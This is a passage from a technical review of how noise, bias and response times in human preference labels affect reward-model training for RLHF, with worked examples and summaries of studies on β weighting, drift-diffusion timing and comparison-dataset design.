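The researchers describe β as a weight that reduces the influence of biased labels, but their loss, −log σ(β × gap), puts β inside the likelihood. This makes little difference at extreme values of β, because a label with β near 0 has almost no influence either way, but it matters more at intermediate values. Suppose one label favours the correct answer with β = 1 and three favour the biased answer with β = 0.2. The fitted gap favours the correct answer by 0.74 with β inside the likelihood and by 0.51 with β as a weight.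 In this example, both methods favour the correct answer as long as the biased labels' β is less than a third of the correct label's.

The researchers simulated the biased labels in these experiments. They took multiple-choice questions from two datasets designed to provoke cognitive biases and paired the correct or least biased answer with one that reflected the bias. In the main tests, they marked the biased answer as preferred in three out of four labels. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. In the larger experiment, the resulting language model answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. With β fixed at 1, training on the same labels reduced accuracy to about 2%.

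The method works because β depends on the answer as well as the question. If β depended only on the question, the majority answer would get the higher score whenever β was positive, and here the majority answer was wrong. In the smaller experiment, accuracy was 54.6% when the researchers set β from the chosen answer alone, 9.4% when they set it only from how likely the question was to provoke a bias, and 9.9% when they fixed it at 1.

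The method is better understood as a filter that removes labels the judge considers biased than as a model of how people choose, because β depends on which answer the rater picks. Suppose the correct answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 1 if the rater picks it and 0.2 if the rater picks the biased one. The formula then gives the two choices probabilities of 73.1% and 45.0%, which add up to more than 100%.

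The method's success depends on how accurately the judge identifies each bias. In the larger experiment, performance on each of the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with over 85% accuracy improved by more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed β. Performance on the four types it identified with under 55% accuracy improved by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find types where the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those types. Their baselines used fixed or random values of β. Comparing the method with a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone would show how much the simulated human labels contributed.

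Most comparisons in RLHF have no correct answer to check against. When a rater prefers a reassuring answer to a more informative one, a judge might label this a bias even though the rater does value reassurance. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model override what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic.

### Inferring utility through a model of the chooser

Cognitive scientists have built models of how noise and context produce choices, and a developer can use these in place of the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) adapt one to infer utility. In their example, 70% of people choose a trip to Paris over a trip to London when both include free coffee. Adding a third option, London without coffee, might raise the share choosing London with coffee from 30%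 to 40%.

In the model, a person has a stable utility for each option but perceives it with normally distributed noise. The person also compares the options one attribute at a time, judging, sometimes wrongly, which has the higher value or whether the two are about equal. They combine these impressions to estimate each option's utility and choose the option with the highest estimate.

Context matters because comparisons with other options provide evidence about utility. If utilities are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, learning only that an option is better than one other randomly drawn option raises its expected utility from 0 to 0.56. The London trip with coffee is clearly better than the one without, so its expected utility rises. Paris isn't clearly better than either London trip, so its expected utility rises less. A reversal that others take as evidence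 against stable preferences can therefore come from someone who has a stable utility but is unsure what it is.

The likelihood of a choice is an average over everything the person might have perceived:

P(choice) = ∫ P(choice given perceptions) × P(perceptions given options and utility)

This is too slow to compute directly, so De Peuter and colleagues simulate many choosers with known utilities and noise levels, then train neural networks to approximate the result. Fitting the trained model to real choices gives estimates of both the utility and the noise. These estimates are possible because the model assumes a particular choice process, places prior limits on the noise, and treats utility as a weighted sum of known features.

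The researchers compared this model with a context logit, in which the importance of each feature shifts with the average features of the available options. They also combined the two models. The table shows each model's total negative log-likelihood on held-out choices, where a lower value means better predictions.

| Choices | Bradley–Terry | Context logit | Cognitive model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
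| Three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Two voting districts, by compactness | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Six cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Three rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The cognitive model beat Bradley–Terry on every dataset, but the context logit predicted best on the car data. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that the car data had too few different sets of options to train their networks well.

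The voting-district data allowed a more direct test of the utilities inferred from pairwise choices, because separate groups of people had ranked six sets of districts by compactness. Agreement between these rankings and those implied by the inferred utilities, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.162 for Bradley–Terry, 0.286 for the context logit, 0.622 for the cognitive model and 0.525 for the combined model. If there are no ties, Bradley–Terry ordered 58% of pairs the same way people's rankings did, and the cognitive model ordered 81% the same way.

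The context logit predicted the district choices better than the cognitive model did, but its utilities agreed less with the rankings. A model that predicts choices better therefore does not necessarily estimate utility better. However, the test used only six rankings, too few to produce the reported p < 0.001 unless repeated fits count as separate observations. The researchers also had to restrict the noise and context parameters to get utilities consistent with the rankings, and they drew on prior knowledge of how the cognitive model works to restrict it.

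Another test fitted the models to up to 25 of each person's recorded property choices, adding the most informative one at each step. After every step, the cognitive model predicted the remaining choices better than Bradley–Terry or the context logit. This advantage with little data could be useful in reward modelling, where most responses appear in only one comparison.

Nobody has tested the model on written responses from a language model. A developer would first have to describe each response as a list of features, and De Peuter and colleagues note that the model leaves out reading and interpretation. Raters may form much of their impression while reading and interpreting a response, and much of the noise may arise then too.

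### Noise that follows features of the behaviour

Some methods try to remove wrong labels instead of modelling how they arise. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested one called RIME on simulated robots that learn to move using comparisons of short clips. RIME keeps labels that agree with the reward model's current predictions and discards or reverses those that disagree strongly. It assumes that errors are scattered at random.

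Random errors are relatively easy to find this way. If 20% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, about 80% of the labels on any kind of clip are right. The reward model learns the correct preference from the majority, so the wrong labels disagree with its predictions.

Now suppose the same number of errors all fall on a quarter of the clips, perhaps those where the robot moves unsteadily, so that 80% of the labels there are wrong. The reward model learns the wrong preference for those clips, which makes the correct labels look like errors. The filter may then remove them while keeping the wrong ones. No positive β can represent these errors, because the better clip loses more than half the time.

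Filtering also fails when the wrong labels are on pairs where the reward model's prediction is close to 50%. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 95%, a correct label has a loss of 0.05 and a wrong one has a loss of 3.0. At 52%, the losses are 0.65 and 0.73, which are too close to tell the labels apart.

Li and colleagues used a scripted teacher to label comparisons by the true reward, and reversed some of the labels according to different rules. The table gives the robots' average final score over five runs with 30% of labels wrong. Higher scores are better.

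| Which labels are wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 30% | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs that differ greatly in the force on the robot's joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs where the reward model is least sure | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs chosen for both similarity and uncertainty | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Structured errors did more damage than random ones on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but not in these tests on Walker. Standard deviations between runs ranged from 70 to 228 points, so many individual differences could be due to chance. The overall pattern was similar at lower noise levels. With 10% of labels wrong, structured errors gave a lower average score than random errors in 20 of the 24 combinations of a task with one of eight kinds of structured error.

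At least one of three methods with no filter for wrong labels did better than RIME in 94% of settings on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. A developer who filters labels on the assumption that errors are random may therefore do worse than one who doesn't filter at all.

Some structured errors did little harm, however. Errors on clips with similar movements often reverse only a small difference in reward. Li and colleagues also had a language model that can read images compare pictures from a task in which a cart balances a pole. It got 45.8% of the labels wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but most of the errors were on pairs of similar images. Training on its labels gave an average score of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random.

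## Response times and stated strength as extra evidence

Besides recording which response a rater picks, a developer can use the labelling interface to time the decision and ask how much better the chosen response is. People usually decide faster and report stronger preferences when the utility gap between the responses is large, so either measurement might help the developer separate the gap from the noise.

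### Evidence that builds up over time

Psychologists often explain decision times with the drift-diffusion model. As a rater compares A with B, the evidence starts at zero and drifts towards A at an average rate v. Random fluctuations, with a standard deviation of 1 over one unit of time, push it up and down along the way. The rater picks A when the evidence reaches a and picks B when it reaches −a. A high v means that the evidence strongly favours A, and a high a means that the rater is cautious and waits for more evidence before answering. The model gives

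probability of picking A = σ(2av)

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)). To derive the probability, call it P and use the fact that the average of exp(−2v × evidence) stays at 1 throughout the decision. Then P × e^(−2av) + (1 − P) × e^(2av) = 1, which gives P = σ(2av). The final evidence is a × (2P − 1) on average, which equals a × tanh(av). Since the evidence grows by v per unit of time, dividing by v gives the mean time.

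Without response times, this is the Bradley–Terry model with log-odds of 2av. A cautious rater with weak evidence (a = 1, v = 0.5) picks A 73.1% of the time, and so does a hasty rater with strong evidence (a = 0.5, v = 1). But the cautious rater takes 0.92 time units on average, and the hasty one 0.23.

A developer who knows both the choice share and the mean time can recover a and v. If each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(av). Dividing it by the mean time gives v/a, which is 0.5 for the cautious rater and 2 for the hasty one. Half the log-odds of choosing A is av, which is 0.5 for both raters. Multiplying av by v/a gives v², and dividing av by v/a gives a².

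### Where times add the most

With a = 1, the model predicts these choices and times:

| v | Share picking A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Near a tie, the share of people who pick A changes quickly with v, while response time hardly changes. When the preference is strong, nearly everyone picks A, but response time still falls by about a third as v rises from 2 to 3.

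*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses response times to find a person's favourite option with limited questioning. The method divides the average choice on each pair by the average time, then fits the results as a weighted sum of the options' features. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to people's choices and times in three datasets about food and snacks, then used the fitted models to simulate answers. With the simulated times, the method found the best option more reliably than one that used only choices. Because the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, this doesn't show how well the method works for people who don't.

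Among 42 people choosing between food gambles, the fitted caution parameter a ranged from 0.72 to 2.47. If v is simply the utility gap, then β is 2a, so differences in caution alone made β about 3.4 times as large for the most cautious person as for the least cautious.

### Training a reward model on timed labels

A reward dataset usually has one label per pair, so there is no average time to divide by. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, train a second model to predict the mean time for each pair. Dividing by this prediction would be risky, because a predicted time that is 10% too high makes the estimated gap 9% too low. They correct for this with the loss

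[Y − (T − t) × g₀ − t × g]²

Here a = 1, Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the recorded time, t is the predicted mean time, g₀ is a rough estimate of the gap from ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and g is the new estimate. If t is 10% too high and g₀ is 10% too low, g is only 0.9% too low because the two errors multiply. Either error therefore has little effect on g if the other is small.

In one simulation with 2,000 pairs, adding response times through a version of this loss cut the average squared error in the reward from 13.1 to 9.3 at a = 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 at a = 2.5. The reward lost by picking the wrong option on new pairs fell by only 15% and 18%, respectively, so response times improved the estimates of the reward gaps more than the choices based on them. Sawarni and colleagues also tested images generated from text prompts, using a published reward model for the "true" rewards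 and simulating both the choices and the times. None of these tests used human response times.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, need weaker assumptions about time. They sort the comparisons within a group, such as all those by one rater, from fastest to slowest, and train the reward model to give faster choices larger gaps. A slow rater's times then never compete with a quick rater's. For two comparisons with predicted gaps s₁ and s₂, where the rater answered the first one faster, the model maximises

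[e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1)] × [e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)]

The likelihood is 0.39 when the faster choice has a gap of 1.5 and the slower one has a gap of 0.5. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.19. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to the usual Bradley–Terry formula, so a developer can mix timed and untimed labels.

On artificial items with simulated times, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training while using 61–83% as much data. Shuffling the times was a check that the gain came from the times and not from the ranking procedure. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran a test on text, but they measured strength by how much annotators agreed with one another, so it provides no evidence about response times.

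### Anonymous raters with different tastes

Response times might also help when a dataset pools people who disagree. In the earlier college-advice example, the information lowers utility by 1 for 80% of students and raises it by 20 for the rest. Including it raises average utility by 3.2, but the pooled choices favour leaving it out. If v equals each student's utility gap and a = 1, the students who benefit decide in 0.05 time units on average, compared with 0.76 for the others. Dividing the average choice by the average time still gives the wrong sign (−0.66), because this calculation treats the students as one person.

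Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by weighting each choice by its response time. They derive the only smooth weighting for which a person's weighted choices average to that person's v, whatever v is. Averaging over many people then gives the population's mean v, +3.2 in this example, even if each person answers only once and nobody records who they are. At a = 1, a choice made in 0.05 time units gets a weight of 19, and one made in 0.76 gets about 0.38.

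A careless click after 0.05 time units therefore counts about 50 times as much as an answer after 0.76. The main method also assumes that everyone has the same a, although the food-gamble fits suggest that a varies widely. It estimates a mainly from the fastest answers. Echenique and colleagues report that, on simulated data and on human choices between payments at different dates, their method worked better than using choices alone.

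In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) aim to build a reward model that adapts to a new person from a few of their choices, without retraining. They prove that a model given only choices can keep making wrong predictions however many examples it receives, and that adding response times solves this problem. The proof covers a one-layer network with a restricted form. Under their assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on the same choices would recover the person's preferences, so the limit comes from the network as much as from the labels. They tested the approach on simulated data and on human decision data.

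Echenique and colleagues point out that the standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times. Developers therefore have no large collection of timed text comparisons for testing these methods.

### Human times on a perceptual task

Xing analysed response times from an experiment by Tavares and colleagues, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars. The better bar was the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the gap in quality, from 0 to 3 steps in either direction, so Xing didn't have to infer it from the choices.

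Sensitivity varied sixfold between people. Each step of quality raised the log-odds of picking the better bar by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and 2.70 for the most sensitive, so at a gap of one step they picked the better bar 61% and 94% of the time. In the drift-diffusion model, the mean time on a tie is a², where a measures caution. If caution alone explained the sixfold difference, the most sensitive person would take 36 times as long over ties as the least sensitive. That is implausible given that ties took 2.2 seconds on average, so people probably also differed in how well they judged the angles.

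A single label carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the gap's size, and average times fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Identifying the size exactly would take nearly 2 bits if all seven levels were equally common, so one response time provides only about 2% of the information needed, though this could add up over thousands of labels.

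People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. One extra second of looking at a bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step of quality. Looking may influence the choice, but people may also look longer at the bar they are about to choose.

### Hidden differences stay hidden

Xing concludes from these results that response times let a developer tell a near-tie from a large difference that raters fail to detect. The experiment doesn't test this, because nothing hid the larger differences from participants. The drift-diffusion model predicts that raters can take equally long on near-ties and on pairs with a large hidden difference.

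Write v = k × gap, where k measures how much of the difference the rater's attention turns into evidence. Then β = 2ak. With a = 1, three pairs might look like this:

| Pair | True gap | v | Raters who pick the better response | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close (k = 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Hidden (k = 0.025) | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Hidden, and polish makes the worse response look better | 2 | −1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |

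The close pair and the plain hidden pair have the same full distribution of response times, because the model's predictions depend only on a and v, which are equal for the two pairs. Response times separate caution (a) from the strength of the evidence (v), but they identify only the product of k and the utility gap, just as choices identify only the product of β and the gap.

The polished pair is worse for a developer who relies on response times, because raters choose the wrong response quickly. Any method that treats a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference will infer that raters strongly prefer the wrong response. Response time measures how large the difference between the responses seems to the rater, which may differ from its actual size.

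Inattention would show up in response times if it made raters stop early instead of weakening the evidence. With a = 0.2 and v = 0.25, choices still split 52.5% to 47.5%, but the mean response time falls to 0.04. A developer could infer that these raters were hasty, but not whether a careful reader would have found a difference, since people may also answer quickly when two good responses are plainly equal.

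### Reading, interruptions and hurry

Recorded times include reading time, which varies with the length of the responses. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word responses take 150 seconds to read and two 150-word responses take 75. If the decision itself takes 10 seconds in both cases, the totals are 160 and 85 seconds. A method that divides choices by total times will estimate that the preference between the shorter responses is 1.9 times as strong, even though the raters' preferences and caution are the same.

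Time spent on things other than deciding, such as reading, matters less in laboratory tasks. The bandit simulations worked about as well with total response times as with decision times alone, but the added time was constant for each person and averaged only about 0.7 seconds in the food-gamble data. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that in language tasks the added time may depend on the text. Subtracting an estimate of reading time would help, but raters probably start comparing before they finish reading, so the two can't be cleanly separated.

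An interruption lengthens the response time, which makes a strong preference look weak. The bandit researchers dropped answers from the snack data that took less than 0.2 seconds or were more than five standard deviations slower than average. Such rules remove an answer delayed by a lunch break, but not one delayed by ten seconds spent on a message. Ranking the times limits the effect of extreme values, though the interrupted comparison still gets the wrong rank.

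Raters can also change their speed on purpose, particularly if they earn a fixed amount per label. Suppose a rater with v = 0.5 hurries and lowers a from 1 to 0.5. Their chance of picking A falls from 73.1% to 62.2%, and their mean time falls from 0.92 to 0.24. The ratio v/a doubles, so a developer who assumes a is constant will conclude that the preference is now twice as strong, when the labels have only become noisier. Grouping labels by rater doesn't prevent this if the same person hurries on some pairs and not on others. Raters who know someone is timing them may also wait before clicking to look careful.

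### "Much better" and "slightly better"

Asking people how strongly they prefer an option avoids the problems of timing, because reading speed and interruptions don't affect the answer. The answer still depends on how people use the words that describe strength. Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that the additional judgement for each pair takes extra effort, and that people may not judge the strength of their own preferences well.

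Suppose a rater perceives the utility gap plus a random error, picks A if the total is positive, and says "much better" if it exceeds a threshold. In the table, the gap, β and the threshold are all 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Change | Picks A | Says A is much better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| The gap halves | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| The errors double in size, so β halves | 62.2% | 50.0% |
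| The rater notices only half the gap | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| The rater's threshold is 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% |

Plain choices can't distinguish a smaller gap from larger errors, but here the graded answers can. When either one leads the rater to pick A 62.2% of the time, larger errors produce more "much better" answers than a smaller gap does. But as with response times, a difference the rater overlooks has the same effect as a smaller one.

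The method also needs the threshold to stay the same. A rater with a gap of 1, β = 1 and a threshold of 2 gives the same answers as one with a gap of 0.5, β = 2 and a threshold of 1. Comparing two raters therefore requires assuming that "much better" means the same amount of utility to both. The meaning may also change for one person, who may save "much better" for larger gaps after judging several lopsided pairs. Some people may also use it to mean that they are sure rather than that the gap is large. If their threshold grows in proportion to their errors, doubling the errors lowers both percentages exactly as halving the gap does.

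In the earlier repeat test on text, people were more likely to prefer the same response again three days later if they had first called it "much better" rather than "slightly better". This result fits whether the words express the size of the gap or how sure people are, since people should repeat a choice more often in both cases. A developer who doubts that raters share a scale could rank each rater's graded answers separately, as *ResponseRank* does with response times. This assumes only that each rater uses stronger words for larger gaps, but it discards the information about absolute size that made it possible to tell larger errors from a smaller gap.

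## Designing the comparison dataset

A developer with a budget of 10,000 labels has to decide which pairs to show, how often to repeat them, what order to show them in and what question to ask. The best choices depend on where the noise comes from. A dataset designed for noise of one fixed size usually can't reveal that the size varies, so developers who want to check the standard model have to plan that check before they collect any labels.

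### What to collect under each account

If the noise is fixed, developers should label new pairs rather than relabel old ones. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the more detailed of two responses. The true share of people who prefer it averages 50% across pairs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. One label on each of 1,000 pairs gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while five labels on each of 200 pairs give 2.0 points. Both plans average out the raters' errors equally well, but the second samples fewer pairs.

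If β varies between pairs, developers also need repeats and closed loops, such as A against B, B against C and A against C. If the log-odds are 1 for all three pairs, as in the earlier loop example, they need about 120 labels on each pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the inconsistency at the 5% significance level. That is 360 labels on three responses, so loops can only be a small part of a dataset. If developers sort pairs into types beforehand, such as two samples from one model or from different models, they can pool many loops with fewer labels each. They should also record how often raters saw each pair, because a different mix of pairs can change the fitted ranking.

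If tiredness or earlier judgements affect a rater's later judgements, developers should randomise the order of pairs. This doesn't remove the effect, but it stops it from falling mainly on one kind of pair, such as pairs of long responses. To measure the effect, developers can use anchor pairs, which many raters judge at different points in a session. Half the raters see one set of anchors early and another set late, and the other half see the sets in the reverse order, so nobody judges the same pair twice and differences between the sets cancel out. For each judgement, the dataset should record the rater, the session, the position in the session, the time, and which response was on the left.

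If raters construct their preferences on the spot, developers should randomly vary the wording of the question and let raters decline to choose. It helps to offer "equally good" and "I can't tell" as separate answers, because the first suggests a small utility gap and the second a low β. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave language models similar options, "equal" and "depends", when asking them about moral dilemmas. It excluded both answers from the rankings and reported their frequency separately. Human raters might use "I can't tell" to avoid difficult reading. A developer can check for this by including pairs in which one response contains a deliberate error.

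These checks leave fewer labels for new pairs, but they don't require many. If the developer uses 1,000 of the 10,000 labels on anchors, half early and half late, there is an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct choices from 75% to 67%, provided the judgements are independent.

### Why an even split may carry little information

Developers often want more labels on pairs that split raters evenly. The usual justification comes from Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label can pin down an unknown quantity. If the developer knows β and any default, Xing gives the information about the utility gap as

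information per label = β² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of raters who pick A. The variance of an estimate from n labels is roughly 1 / (n × information). For a given β, the information is highest when p is 50%. But β also affects the information directly, and a low β can produce an even split by itself.

| Pair | True gap | β | Raters who pick the better response | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
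|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.1 | 1 | 52.5% | 0.249 | 16 |
| Clear | 2 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 38 |
| Hidden | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.0006 | about 6,400 |

The close and hidden pairs split raters in the same way, but a label on the close pair provides 400 times as much information about the gap. Even the figure of 6,400 assumes that the developer knows β, which can't be inferred from labels alone. At β = 0 with no default, each label is a coin flip, so it is as unpredictable as possible but provides no information about the responses.

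Carelessness has a similar effect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who judges some pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If the rater is careful half the time, the choice share moves only half as far from 50% as it would with full care, and near an even split each label carries a quarter of the information.

### What a better judgement is worth

Sometimes a developer only needs to know which response is better. Suppose the gap is either +δ or −δ, so that δ is half the distance between the two possibilities. Xing proves that any method with an error rate of at most α needs at least

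4(1 − 2α)² / (βδ)²

labels. For a 5% error rate, this is 3.24 / (βδ)². The bound is a minimum, and no method reaches it here. The best method in this case is a majority vote, which needs about three times as many labels.

| βδ | Each rater's chance of being right | Lower bound on labels | Labels needed for a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | about 3 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 59.9% | about 20 | about 67 |
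| 0.2 | 55.0% | 81 | about 270 |

When the signal is weak, doubling β cuts the number of labels needed to about a quarter. A slower or assisted judgement that doubles β is therefore worth up to four times the price of an ordinary one. More generally, it pays when

price of the better label / price of the ordinary label < (higher β / ordinary β)²

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combined human and automated labelling, reports that annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. A $0.70 label is a better buy than a $0.10 label only if it raises β by a factor of at least 2.6. If βδ = 0.2 for the cheap labels, a majority vote using them costs about $27. If the expensive labels triple β, the vote needs about 30 of them and costs $21. If they only double β, it needs 67 and costs $47.

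The rule is less exact when raters are already fairly reliable. Doubling βδ from 1 to 2 reduces the number of labels needed for the majority vote from 11 to 3, and doubling it again leaves 1, the minimum. The rule also assumes that the assistance doesn't add a default. An AI assistant that always argues for the more polished response could make raters more consistent but also more often wrong.

To estimate how much help raises β, a developer can have similar groups of raters judge the same pairs with and without it. If the log-odds double on every pair, β has probably doubled. Some pairs should have two equally good options, since a default would move choices between them away from 50%. Others should contain a deliberate error, to check that the help leads raters to the right answer.

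*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) also recommends more effort per comparison when human labels are the bottleneck. It suggests having people pick the best of a larger number, N, of candidates, and says this takes at most log₂ N pairwise comparisons, rounded up. That is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of eight takes seven comparisons over three rounds, and a break-even calculation should count all seven.

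### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which pair to label next. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its method on the intuition that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore the most informative. It reports consistent improvements over existing methods in reward model accuracy and in picking the best of several responses.

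The intuition is sound when β is the same for every pair. When β varies, the algorithm can't distinguish near-ties from large differences that raters overlook. Labels on pairs with overlooked differences do little to reduce its uncertainty about the gap, so it may use much of the labeling budget on them. Xing concludes that choosing queries well can't make up for raters' lack of attention.

A developer can instead send some evenly split pairs to a more careful judge. If fact-checking raises β to 1, at least eight of ten fact-checked labels will favour the same response 89% of the time for the hidden pair in the table, but only 11% of the time for the close pair. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a similar procedure, in which a stronger language model judges the pairs on which the reward model is most uncertain. The approach depends on the stronger judge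 detecting differences that the ordinary one misses.

It is also unclear how much active selection helps in practice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a rule that selects first by the language model's uncertainty and then by the difference in reward, and found that random selection was hard to beat at the same budget. This may be because a modern language model's own responses already provide a rich set of pairs, so the result is not evidence that β varies. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), the best strategy depended on the budget. The Swiss InfoGain method produced more varied and informative comparisons when labels were scarce, while a different method gave better rankings than random pairs when labels were almost unlimited.

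Choosing raters raises a similar problem because, as Liu and colleagues prove, the rater with the highest β is not always the most informative. For a gap of 2, the information formula gives 0.105 units of information about the size of the gap for a label from a rater with β = 1, but only 0.022 for one from a rater with β = 3. The rater with β = 3 picks the better response 99.8% of the time, so the developer learns little from the label about how much better it is. If the developer only wants to know which response is better, a higher β always helps.

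### How often to ask the same person

Repeats are also useful when people want different things, because pooled choices can favour an option with lower average utility, as the college-advice example showed. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many times each person must answer the same question before a developer can rank AI models by average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, repeated answers are independent, and β is known and the same for everyone.

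One answer per person is not enough, because it reveals only the average probability of choosing A. With d answers per person, we can estimate each person's gap by maximum likelihood, keep it within the possible range and average the results. This average can be biased, because the estimate for a person whose true gap is the largest possible can be too low but never too high. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so d has to grow as 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models.

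Aiyer and Shao's better methods need a number of repeats that grows only as log(1/Δ). Halving Δ then adds a fixed number of repeats instead of quadrupling them. In one method, a person who picks A in W of d answers gets the score

(1/β) × [H(W) − H(d − W)]

where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. For someone with a true gap of 1 at β = 1, the score averages 0.46 with one answer, 0.82 with three, 0.93 with five and 0.99 with ten.

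They also prove that no method can improve on logarithmic growth. The probability that a person gives a particular sequence of d answers is a polynomial of degree at most d in their choice probability. Two populations therefore produce identically distributed data if the average of each power of the choice probability, up to the dth, is the same in both. This can happen even when average utility favours A in one population and B in the other.

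Another of their methods doesn't need many answers from everyone. It chooses the number of answers at random for each person and gives later answers more weight to compensate. In simulations with varying Δ, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 answers per person. Even this may be more than existing data can provide. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, mostly on different prompts.

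The number of repeats needed also depends on how strong the preferences are. With the scoring formula above, five answers bring the bias below 10% for someone whose log-odds are 1, but someone whose log-odds are 5 would have to answer about 80 times. In the college-advice example, the students who gain 20 points would make the same choice every time, so repeating the question could not show how much they benefit.

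The results don't cover noise that varies. Suppose half the population prefers A by 1 with β = 0.5, and the other half prefers B by 0.8 with β = 1. A's average utility is higher by 0.1. A developer who assumes β = 1 for everyone estimates the two groups' utility gaps (A minus B) as 0.5 and −0.8, and concludes that B is better by 0.15 on average.

### Changing how raters answer

So far, the aim has been to collect data that reveal how raters choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead influenced raters to choose in line with a given preference model. They studied multi-step tasks in which raters compare short clips of behaviour.

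The usual model for such clips is the partial-return model, in which people compare the total reward within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed an alternative based on regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Both models apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between the clips, whether in total reward or in regret.

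Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The steps towards the destination have no regret. Each step away has a regret of 2, because it loses a point and adds another step to the remaining journey. The second clip therefore has a total regret of 4, and the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98.2% of the time.

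The models can also differ in how they handle luck. If buying a lottery ticket is a bad bet, the partial-return model still favours a clip in which the ticket wins, while the regret model counts the purchase as a mistake whatever the result.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons made according to regret identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, while comparisons made according to partial return may not. In the vehicle example, adding 2 points to every step doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, but each step now earns 1 point instead of losing 1, so the best behaviour is never to arrive. Knox and colleagues also report that the regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial return model did.

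Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game and then asked them to compare clips of it. The researchers tried several ways to bring people's answers closer to each model's predictions.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's partial return or regret on screen | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
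| Trained people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Trained people, then asked about a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changed the wording of the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage answers based on partial return, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage answers based on regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. They suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Answers were also close to the regret model without training, which left less room for a shift.

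Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider both the reward in the clip and the position it left the vehicle in. Instead, the question significantly moved answers towards the regret model.

The significance tests compare individual labels, and most groups had only nine or ten people, so a few people could strongly influence the results. The findings also apply mainly to long tasks, because the models make much the same predictions when people compare single responses from a chatbot.

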